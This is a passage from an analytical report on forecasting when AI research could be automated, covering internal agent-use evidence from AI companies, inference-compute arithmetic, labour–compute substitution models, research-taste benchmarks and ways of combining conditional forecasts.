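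METR's study inside Anthropic offers a partial check. According to The Indian Express, it found that researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is compatible with the 26 percent if Claude mostly leads routine work. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

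Staff surveys give much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. Forecasters should give such surveys almost no weight when judging whether any milestone has been reached.

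OpenAI's evidence for its research intern also comes from inside the company. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether its agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them between January and July 2026, leaving out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of the judged tasks of that length without help. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim to have an intern, because its definition allows for human direction, but agents that need this much help are far from being an automated coder.

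The type of work agents do matters as well as how often they succeed. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use grew in every category between January and August, including monitoring training runs and giving technical help, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. An automated coder mainly has to build and run, while a superhuman AI researcher also has to decide and design. Output is an imperfect measure of agents' contribution to research, because a one-sentence decision to drop a project can save months of work.

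OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The total includes time that agents spend on failed approaches.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports one of the few tests run outside a large AI company. In two case studies, Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the unpublished work rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

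The agents could do the coding, but the projects still failed, which suggests that the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher may arrive more than a year apart. However, two cases can't establish a success rate, people may judge a machine's answer to their own question harshly, and newer models might do better.

There is some evidence that research judgement is improving too. The Decoder reports that scores on an Anthropic test of it, based on 129 moments in research, rose from 51 to 64 percent in six months. With so few items, each score has a margin of error of more than eight points, and the test is Anthropic's own. One commenter on the AI Futures post reads several academic studies as showing that models from around 2024 already had roughly the research taste of a PhD student at a top university. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rejected projects, unless coming up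 with a promising idea is much easier than seeing a project through.

### Whether a company can afford to run the researchers

A forecast of automated research has to account for the compute needed to create a capable system and the compute needed to run enough copies of it. A company that has spent its budget on creating the system may not be able to afford to run enough copies.

Dean worked through the second demand for AI 2027. In the scenario, the leading company has about 7 million H100-equivalents in early 2027 and uses 6 percent of them, about 400,000, to run AI researchers. Dean assumes the company has designed its own chip for running models. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes (TB) of memory, can read 720 TB per second from it, and has the processing speed of 100 H100s, so the company needs about 4,000 of them.

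The speed at which a chip can read its memory usually limits how fast it runs a model. To produce each token, a word or piece of a word, the chip has to read the entire model and its record of the text so far. One loaded model can serve many copies at once, each with its own record. Dean's calculation for 1,000 chips, a quarter of the total, goes as follows:

- A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 5 TB.
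- After setting aside 1.8 TB for other purposes, each chip has 11 TB left for the copies' records, which Dean calculates is enough for 440 copies.
- To produce one token for every copy, the chip reads 5 + 11 = 16 TB, so each copy produces 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens per second.
- 1,000 chips therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each.

The company could instead spread each model over ten chips and serve only ten copies from each group of chips. The 1,000 chips would run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy would work 30 times as fast, but the chips' total output would fall to about a fifteenth. For early 2027, Dean chose a setup between these two, with 300,000 copies running on all 4,000 chips at 230 tokens per second each, or about 20 times the speed of human thought.

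Dean's figure of 440 copies per chip depends on an unstated assumption that the model stores each copy's record about ten times more compactly than the standard formula implies. By that formula, a model with the dimensions he gives would need about 250 gigabytes for each record, so only 44 copies would fit on a chip. More compact designs exist, so the figure is reasonable, but without one the same chips would run a tenth as many copies at 45 tokens per second.

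About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, a tenth of Dean's number for early 2027. These agents need more supervision than the ones he had in mind and probably run more slowly.

The number of researchers that a fleet of AI copies can replace is its total output divided by the output needed for one researcher's work, so even a large fleet may replace few people. Dean's 300,000 copies produce about 6 trillion tokens a day. If a researcher's daily work takes a million tokens, the fleet does the work of 6 million people. If the system succeeds only by making many long attempts and checking them all, a day's work might take a billion tokens, and the fleet replaces 6,000 people. At 10 billion tokens it replaces 600, perhaps fewer than the company already employs. The system can do the research in all three cases, and a benchmark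 that ignores token use would give it the same score.

The AI Futures Project included its 5 percent rule in the definition of an automated coder, so a system that needs far more than 5 percent of the company's compute doesn't count. Suppose a company has 1,000 coders and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Its automated coders could use 87,000 H100-equivalents, or 87 for each person they replace. At Dean's projected 2026 cost of $20,000 each, those 87 would cost $1.7 million, or about $290,000 a year if they last six years, which is roughly the cost of a well-paid engineer.

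Some researchers already use more than that, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used over $600 of inference a day, or about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, and these agents assist people instead of replacing them. But if replacing a coder takes as much inference as the heaviest users consume now, the system could fail the 5 percent rule even if its work was good enough.

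A company could ignore the rule and give its AI researchers half of its compute, but that would leave less for experiments. Dean kept their share at 6 percent because he expected AI labour to become abundant while experiments ran short of compute.

Suppose that a system can do all the coding in a leading project, but running enough copies would take half of the company's compute. If the system keeps needing that much compute, the company must have ten times as much in total to bring the share down to 5 percent. That takes about 25 months on the trend path, where the company's compute triples each year, 40 months if it doubles each year, and about seven years if growth slows to 30 percent a year after one more doubling. If engineers also halve the compute needed to run the system each year, these times fall to about 15, 20 and 24 months.

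## Allowing for AI that speeds up its own development

Once AI systems do the research, a laboratory's research labour could grow much faster than its supply of chips. How much a shortage of compute then slows progress depends on how well labour can replace experiments.

Good researchers can avoid some experiments by choosing more promising ideas, testing them on small models and stopping bad runs early. The more AI systems can do this, the less useful a forecast of chips or power is for predicting progress once research is automated.

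### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For AI research it takes this form:

*F* = (*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*F* is research effort, *K* is research compute, *L* is labour, and *γ* is the weight on compute. The exponent *ρ* measures how easily one input replaces the other. Compute and labour are good substitutes if *ρ* is positive and complements if it is negative, in which case a shortage of either one limits research effort. The elasticity of substitution is *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), so *σ* is one when *ρ* is zero.

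Suppose that compute and labour both equal 1 today and have equal weights, so that *F* is also 1. If AI then makes labour unlimited while compute stays fixed, a negative exponent shrinks *L*^*ρ* to zero, and *F* approaches (1/2)^(1/*ρ*). This limit is 4 for an exponent of −0.5 and 32 for −0.2. Tom Davidson uses −0.2 and rounds the limit to 30 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an essay about whether progress in algorithms could keep accelerating on fixed hardware.

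The table shows how much faster research would go with various amounts of labour, if its pace is proportional to *F*.

| Labour multiplied by | *ρ* = −0.5 | *ρ* = −0.2 | *ρ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3× | 2.8× | 3.2× |
| 100 | 3.3× | 6.0× | 10× |
| 1,000 | 3.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 1,000,000 | 4.0× | 24× | 1,000× |
| Unlimited | 4× | 32× | No limit |

At an exponent of −0.2, a thousand times as much labour speeds up research only tenfold. A forecaster who assumes that research reaches the 32-fold limit right after automation would therefore overestimate the initial speed-up.

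The maximum is also proportional to compute. Doubling compute raises research effort by about 40 percent with today's labour, at either negative exponent, but doubles it with unlimited labour. So if labour and compute are complements, automating research makes progress more sensitive to hardware.

One objection is that the limit depends on the date at which the forecaster sets the weights. If a company had as much compute as OpenAI but only one slow researcher, a forecaster who gave labour and compute equal weights, with an exponent of −0.5, would conclude that no number of brilliant researchers could make the company more than four times as fast. Real AI companies are surely much more than four times as fast as that company would be. The ratio of compute to labour has also changed by orders of magnitude without either one becoming a hard limit.

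Davidson finds this argument persuasive against the simple formula, and thinks anyone who uses the formula should choose an exponent above −0.2. But he considers the argument weaker if *K* stands for the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Those models have grown along with the compute supply, so the number of such experiments a company can run may have changed much less than its compute.

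### Estimates from company data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices AI companies have made. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company should shift its spending towards compute, and it should shift more if compute is a good substitute for labour. For a company that minimises its costs, the formula implies

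ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* × ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

where *H* is the number of staff, *w* their wage and *r* the price of compute. The slope of this line is the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu fitted it to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at 2.58, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.6. At that value, the two would be good substitutes, and adding labour could speed up research without limit.

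They also tried a version in which researchers need experiments near the size of the company's largest models. This version measures experiments as research compute divided by training compute, which is roughly the number of large experiments the company can run. It gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra labour without extra experiments would not speed up research.

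The results differ because the price of a unit of compute fell relative to wages, while the price of a large experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute during this time, which suggests that compute is replacing labour if it was getting cheaper relative to wages, but that labour can't replace compute if it was getting more expensive.

The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was constant, an error in its size would not affect the elasticity. But the assumption also makes the number of large experiments constant, and it puts training compute on both sides of the second version's equation. That probably explains much of this version's close fit (R-squared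 of 0.98). The staff figures include people who don't do research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements.

Whitfill and Wu also worked out when automated research would lead to explosive progress on fixed hardware. They use the same research equation as Whitfill and colleagues, but with research effort *F* in place of experiment compute and *φ* in place of 1 − *β*, so algorithms improve at a rate proportional to *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*. The higher *φ* is, the more slowly ideas get harder to find. If the elasticity is above one, explosive growth requires *φ* + *λ* > 1, which they consider possible. If the elasticity is below one, research effort has a maximum, so growth explodes only if *φ* alone exceeds one. They find that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without any automation.

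However, better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. A method that halves the compute needed to train a model lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments of the same quality, and also run more AI researchers. If both inputs grow this way, research effort has no maximum even when they are complements, and *φ* + *λ* > 1 is enough. This doesn't help if experiments have to keep up with the largest models, because better algorithms raise the standard those models set as much as they raise what an experiment can achieve, so the number of large experiments stays the same. The argument therefore depends heavily on how well researchers can learn from small experiments.

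### Whether experiments could settle it

Davidson and researchers at Epoch AI agree that the evidence on substitution is poor. In his essay, Davidson quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other. He has said that it is hard to separate compute for experiments from other compute, and harder still to tell whether compute or researchers caused progress when both were growing. He still draws a tentative conclusion from the companies' history. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill have less confidence in the existing data and argue that new experiments would best improve the evidence.

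*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests several ways to measure how AI progress depends on labour and compute. A laboratory could give teams randomly chosen amounts of each, though this would be expensive. Using AI agents for the labour would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

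Small changes in labour would reveal little about the exponent, however. Under the equal-weights formula, doubling labour raises research effort by 37 percent with an exponent of −0.5 and by 40 percent with −0.2. No survey of managers could detect that difference, although the maximum speed-up is 4 with the first exponent and 32 with the second. With a hundred times as much labour, the speed-ups are 3.3 and 6.0, which a good experiment could tell apart. Only AI agents could supply that much labour at a reasonable cost.

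AI companies may already be generating useful data. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. If OpenAI also published how much its algorithms improved over those months, outsiders could learn something about substitution. But that share started small, so total research labour grew by much less than 100-fold, and OpenAI's other resources were growing too.

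### The structure of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model includes this feedback in its timeline. The forecaster supplies projections of human researchers and of training, experiment and inference compute. The model then goes through a loop:

- Effective compute determines how capable the best AI is.
- More capable AI can do more of the coding, and inference compute limits how many copies can work on it. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run.
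- Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. AI's taste also improves with effective compute.
- The resulting research effort makes algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute. Each further improvement takes more effort because the easier ideas have already gone.

At first, the speed-up comes mainly from automated coding. Once AI can do all the coding, doing it faster does little to ease a shortage of compute for experiments. Further acceleration then depends mostly on research taste, because a researcher who learns twice as much from each experiment needs half as many.

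Improvements in taste alone could then accelerate progress on fixed hardware. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and let *β* be the number of times research effort has to double to keep algorithms improving at the same rate after their efficiency doubles. If *m* is larger than *β*, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. With Eli Lifland's parameters, its probability in the original version of the model was 38 percent.

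METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a model that does not separate taste from software engineering, so it can give a date for automated research but can't describe how fast progress would be afterwards. It also criticises the AI Futures Model for being extremely sensitive to how fast time horizons accelerate, a parameter that could by itself move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A forecaster can therefore take the AI Futures Model's feedback loop seriously without trusting its dates.

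### A tenfold cut in research compute

A 2026 simulation used a modified version of the AI Futures Model to estimate how much a loss of hardware would slow progress. It compared two companies that had just reached the same level of capability. One kept its compute and labour constant. The other cut its compute for running experiments, AI researchers and final training runs to a tenth, then kept it there. In the median case, the company with less compute took about six times as long to reach the next milestone, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

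The original model could not properly simulate a cut in training compute, because it multiplies all the training compute a company has used by the efficiency of its latest algorithms. Suppose a company has used 100 units of training compute and would use another 100 in the coming year, while algorithms become twice as efficient. If it cuts the coming year's training to 10 units, the original formula gives it 110 × 2 = 220 units of effective compute at the end of the year. Of the 120 units it gained, 100 come from applying new algorithms to training it finished before those algorithms existed, so the formula greatly understates the effect of the cut. A modeller could also cut the 100 units already used to 10, but the simulated company would then instantly lose most of its capability, even though it would still have its best model.

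The modified version applies better algorithms only to new compute:

growth of effective compute per year = training compute used per year × current efficiency of algorithms

In the example, efficiency averages about 1.4, so the company finishes the year with 100 + 10 × 1.4 = 114 units. Without the cut, it would have had about 244.

Progress in the smaller company slows tenfold at first, then partly recovers as its algorithms improve. In the long run the slowdown *N* depends on how much research effort falls and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Less research effort directly slows software progress by a factor *k*. At each level of capability, the smaller company also needs 10/*N* times more efficient algorithms to make up for its missing hardware, and algorithms that are already more efficient are harder to improve. Together these effects give

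*N* = *k* × (10/*N*)^*β*, so *N* = (*k* × 10^*β*)^(1/(1+*β*))

For example, if research effort falls fourfold and *β* is 1, the slowdown is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. If ideas barely get harder to find, *N* is close to *k*. If they quickly get much harder to find, better algorithms can't make up for the lost hardware, and *N* approaches 10.

The same formula gives rough estimates for smaller cuts in compute. If a tenfold cut makes progress six times slower, halving compute makes it about 1.7 times slower. A developer on the slowdown path described earlier would have about a fifth as much compute at the end of 2030 as one on the trend path. If both had just automated their research and kept their hardware constant from then on, the first would progress about 3.5 times more slowly. So a spending forecast can still matter a good deal after automation.

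Stopping compute growth also has a large effect in the original model. With Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, stopping the growth of training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 delays the automated coder from 2030 to 2039. The delay depends strongly on when the growth stops.

The model assumes that experiment compute strongly limits research once AI labour is abundant, so these simulations are not independent evidence for a compute bottleneck. The AI Futures Project estimated the strength of this limit by asking AI researchers. Most of the uncertainty about the sixfold figure comes from a different parameter, the current rate of software progress. The modified version also treats all training as one continuous run. If a company sometimes had to train a new model from scratch, losing hardware would slow it down more than the simulations show.

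### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without starting a process that keeps accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it needs no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Even fully automating AI research might not produce one, because ideas could get harder to find faster than AI improves at finding them. METR found that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but the company's compute and staff were also growing, so the finding doesn't settle whether the acceleration is self-sustaining.

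In their model, better algorithms raise capability, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three factors is greater than one:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, the ECI, and estimate its response to algorithms at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Each extra ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

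Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, did not clearly make engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in an earlier survey Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. The survey probably exaggerates the gain, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point seems to be rising, so the latest figure could be higher.

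The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that overall algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. If that is right and research inputs still triple each year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent. The 9 percent estimate would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But OpenAI's rapid growth in coding agents suggests that research inputs may now be more than tripling each year, which would raise the threshold again.

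*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a similarly uncertain answer with a different model. Tadepalli argues that many weak researchers can't replace one excellent one, so AI has to improve in two ways. It must be able to do more kinds of research task, or the remaining human tasks will limit progress. It must also do more work per unit of compute, or the company will have to spread the same chips over more tasks. Acceleration sustains itself only if the returns on both are above one. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with 95 percent intervals that extend well below one.

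In Tadepalli's simulations, progress accelerated on fixed hardware 49 percent of the time. The result depended mostly on how quickly efficiency improved. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* has a comparable median return of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. These forecasts share some data and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Tadepalli also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, which would make acceleration less likely.

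Some accelerations could be temporary. If the low-level code that runs on chips is already 50 percent efficient, AI can make it at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such periods growth spurts. They also consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as training compute keeps up with them. Capability would then stop rising on fixed hardware, however many ideas AI researchers had. Gundlach and colleagues found the same dependence on scale in the move to Transformers.

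Better AI can also add to the feedback by raising revenue, which companies can use to buy more chips, though Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one through algorithms. A forecaster who includes it can't treat spending as a fixed input, because faster AI progress would also raise the spending forecast.

### How fast research taste improves

Until recently, forecasters had to guess how quickly AI's research taste improves. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of it with eight research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. In each task, the AI system being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 does all the coding. The system can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked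 with the same coding agent under the same limits.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best human expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and an AI system needs 10, the system has a multiplier of 2. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

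The multiplier of the best systems doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since, which is 16-fold growth a year. Compute only triples each year on the trend path, so better taste would add much more to a laboratory's experiments than new chips would.

But improvement in the final results has not accelerated. Relative to the human experts, the systems' scores after the full 40 hours have doubled only every 14.6 months. Both findings can be true if scores rise slowly late in an attempt, because a slightly better system can then save many hours of computing. The faster trend would help a laboratory match known results with less computing, but it may be much less help to one that needs better results than anyone has achieved.

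Jaffe and Sherburn entered their estimate into the AI Futures Model. Since December 2025 the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, whereas Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 imply that taste doubles about every 8 points. With the faster rate, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51 to 88 percent. The median date for superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

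Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The extrapolations assume that each ECI point improves taste by the same proportion in frontier research as on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, and that skills they didn't measure, such as choosing which problems to study, improve just as quickly. Both assumptions are doubtful. The tasks use a single chip and give quick, reliable scores, while real laboratories run many large experiments in parallel and often have to invent their own measures of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. An older model's multiplier fell by a similar proportion, so there is no sign that the trend would be slower on messier tasks.

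The change in the AI Futures Model also depends entirely on the most recent data. Before December 2025, one doubling took 15.7 ECI points, about twice as many as Kokotajlo assumes. Using that rate would have lowered the estimated probability of a taste-only singularity instead of raising it. The faster trend covers less than a year, so it could easily change again.

None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented method. Most combined or adjusted known techniques. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so this is only weak evidence that progress will slow once the easy combinations run out. The tasks may be too short to require invention, in which case they can't show whether AI could make a discovery as important as the Transformer.

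Jaffe and Sherburn also added taste to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, which had omitted it. If the value of each experiment doubles every 4.6 ECI points, it rises about 15 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one point also makes AI researchers 15 to 30 percent more productive for the same inference compute. How much each gain contributes depends on the share of research spending it applies to, and the contributions must add up to about 15 percent to reach the threshold. If AI directs all experiments and no money goes to human researchers, the total exceeds the threshold for most of the estimated range.

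Including human salaries changes that result. If a laboratory divides its research spending equally among people, experiments and AI researchers, even the highest estimate for AI researchers gives (15.1 + 30)/3 = 15.0 percent, just below the exact threshold of 15.4. A larger share for experiments would lower the figure further. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models in an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. With a budget like that, the feedback would not yet sustain itself, even if taste improved as quickly in real research as on TasteVal.

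## Combining the links into a dated probability

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that a leading AI developer's compute triples every year until the end of 2030, and a 33 percent chance that an automated coder exists by then. These two numbers are compatible with almost any link between compute and automation. If the tripling would make an automated coder certain, the chance of one without the tripling must be about 4 percent. If compute makes no difference, the chance is 33 percent either way. The tripling could even prevent an automated coder, if the chance of one without the tripling were 47 percent.

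A linked forecast therefore needs conditional forecasts, one for each path that compute might take. The overall probability is

P(automation) = sum over all paths of P(path) × P(automation if that path happens)

The table applies this to the three compute paths to 2030 described earlier. All of its numbers are invented.

| Compute path | Chance of the path | Automated coder by end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
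|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 30% | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Slowdown | 50% | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Stall | 20% | 12% | 15% | 40% |
| All paths | 100% | 20% | 33% | 62% |

The combined probability for 2030 is 0.3 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 15 = 33 percent. If the probability rises steadily between 2030 and 2035, the overall median is late 2033. The median is the end of 2030 on the trend path, spring 2034 on the slowdown path, and an unknown date after 2035 on the stall path. To find the overall median, the forecaster has to combine the paths' probabilities for each year rather than average these dates.

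The result for 2030 stays between 15 and 50 percent whatever chances the forecaster gives the three paths, because those are the lowest and highest conditional probabilities. The conditional probabilities are much harder to estimate than the chances of the paths, and they are easy to misread. Compute will probably keep tripling only if AI companies' revenue keeps growing quickly, which would suggest that AI is becoming more capable. The 50 percent on the trend path reflects this evidence, so it would be too high if a government paid for the same data centres instead.

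Published forecasts combine their links in at least three ways, and each way tends to go wrong differently.

### Multiplying a chain of conditions

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders list ten conditions for AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. They estimate the probability of each and multiply:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
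| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 for an hour of human-level work | 16% |
| Companies develop cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry greatly expands the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
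| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the ten conditions gives 0.4 percent. Only one condition is about the supply of chips and power, so guaranteeing enough of both would raise the result to just 0.9 percent.

One objection is that the conditions are correlated. For example, better algorithms would also make AI cheaper to run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they estimated each probability assuming the earlier conditions had been met. If so, multiplying the probabilities is correct, but the later ones must apply to a world very different from ours. The fifth condition, enough chips and power, gets a 46 percent chance in a world where AI can already learn any job faster than a person, costs less than $25 an hour, and has plenty of robots to work with. Such AI could help design chip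 factories and build power plants, and investors would have strong reasons to pay for them. An estimate of 46 percent therefore seems low, even if it would be reasonable without those assumptions.

Small underestimates also compound quickly across ten factors. If each probability were halfway between its value in the table and 100 percent, the product would be 12 percent, thirty times as high. Nobody can estimate the chance of a cheap robot in 2043 precisely enough to rule out errors of that size.

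Another problem is that the list describes only one route to success. Suppose that five independent quantities each have an even chance of being above average, and that success depends on their sum. The sum has a 50 percent chance of being above average, but there is only about a 3 percent chance that all five quantities are. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips. AI might also automate AI research long before it could do physical work, and the automated researchers could then help meet the remaining conditions.

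Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make a stronger argument when they point out that much easier technologies have taken longer than expected. Self-driving cars, for example, learned more slowly than teenagers do, even though companies spent heavily on them. Listing conditions is a good way to notice possible delays like this one. But multiplying their probabilities gives a poor estimate of the total probability unless the list is short and the forecaster also adds the probabilities of the other routes. The three-path example does this by counting the chance of success on every compute path, including the worst one.

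Several of the ten conditions matter less, or not at all, for automated AI research. A laboratory doesn't need robots to automate its research, and it could afford far more than $25 an hour for an excellent researcher.

### Putting new inputs into a fixed model

A forecaster can also take someone else's model and change only the inputs. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), did this with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors model.

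Cotra's model estimates when developers could afford enough compute to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. It starts from a range of estimates of how much compute this training would have needed with 2020 algorithms. Cotra based these estimates on biology, including the brain's computing power and the computation performed over a human lifetime or over all of evolution. The model then projects the price of compute, spending on the largest training run, and the efficiency of algorithms. From these, it calculates the chance for each year that developers could afford the required compute. Cotra's best guesses put this chance at about 46 percent by 2050.

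FRI ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. Some questions closely matched Cotra's three trends. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into the model, the probability fell to 35 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100. Since Hadshar kept Cotra's estimates of the requirement, the delay of more than twenty years came entirely from the trends. The superforecasters expected more expensive hardware and less spending than Cotra did, which outweighed their expectation of faster algorithmic progress.

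This makes a fixed model useful for measuring how much a disagreement about inputs matters. But the superforecasters would not accept the result as a forecast. Nobody had asked them how much compute transformative AI requires, or whether having enough would lead to it. In the main part of the tournament, their median probability for economic growth above 15 percent by 2100 was 2.75 percent, while the experts' was 19 percent. Growth that fast would be a sign of transformative AI, though AI could meet Cotra's definition without it. The gap between 2.75 and 60 percent is too large for definitions alone to explain. Most of the superforecasters probably didn't believe that affordable compute would be enough for transformative AI.

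The questions also did not closely match what Hadshar needed to estimate. The one about algorithms covered only image recognition in 2024 and 2030. Hadshar had to extend the trend between those two forecasts to 2100, so a small change in what people expected for the 2020s could have a large effect on the estimates for later decades.

Updating a model's inputs can move its date by about a decade, even if its structure stays the same. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model combines a requirement like Cotra's with AI that speeds up research. When he published it, his settings gave a date of 2040 for general AI. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the same model with up-to-date figures gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

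### Simulating many parameters at once

The AI Futures Model treats most of its inputs as uncertain. Each simulation draws a value for every parameter and calculates the date of each milestone. The probability of reaching a milestone by a given year is the share of simulations that reach it by then.

Simulations can handle correlations that a chain of separate estimates can easily miss. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model, research accelerated after full automation at least as strongly as in the AI 2027 forecast in 17 percent of all simulations, and in 35 percent of those in which superhuman coders arrived in 2027. Some of the same parameters produce both an early date and fast progress afterwards, and the AI Futures Project also set the model to draw certain high values together.

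But simulations only cover uncertainty about the parameters. If the model leaves out something important, all of its simulations leave it out, and running more of them won't help. The project's December 2025 revision shows how much this can matter. With Eli Lifland's median parameters, the older model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted it for December 2031. The project divided the difference of about five years as follows:

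| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | About 2 years |
| Updated parameters, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiment compute limits research | About 1 year |

Only about a fifth of the delay came from expecting slower growth in compute and staff, and the compute forecast accounts for only part of that. Counting experiment compute as a limit had a similar effect, even with the same forecast for chips, because it changes how much research progress those chips are expected to produce.

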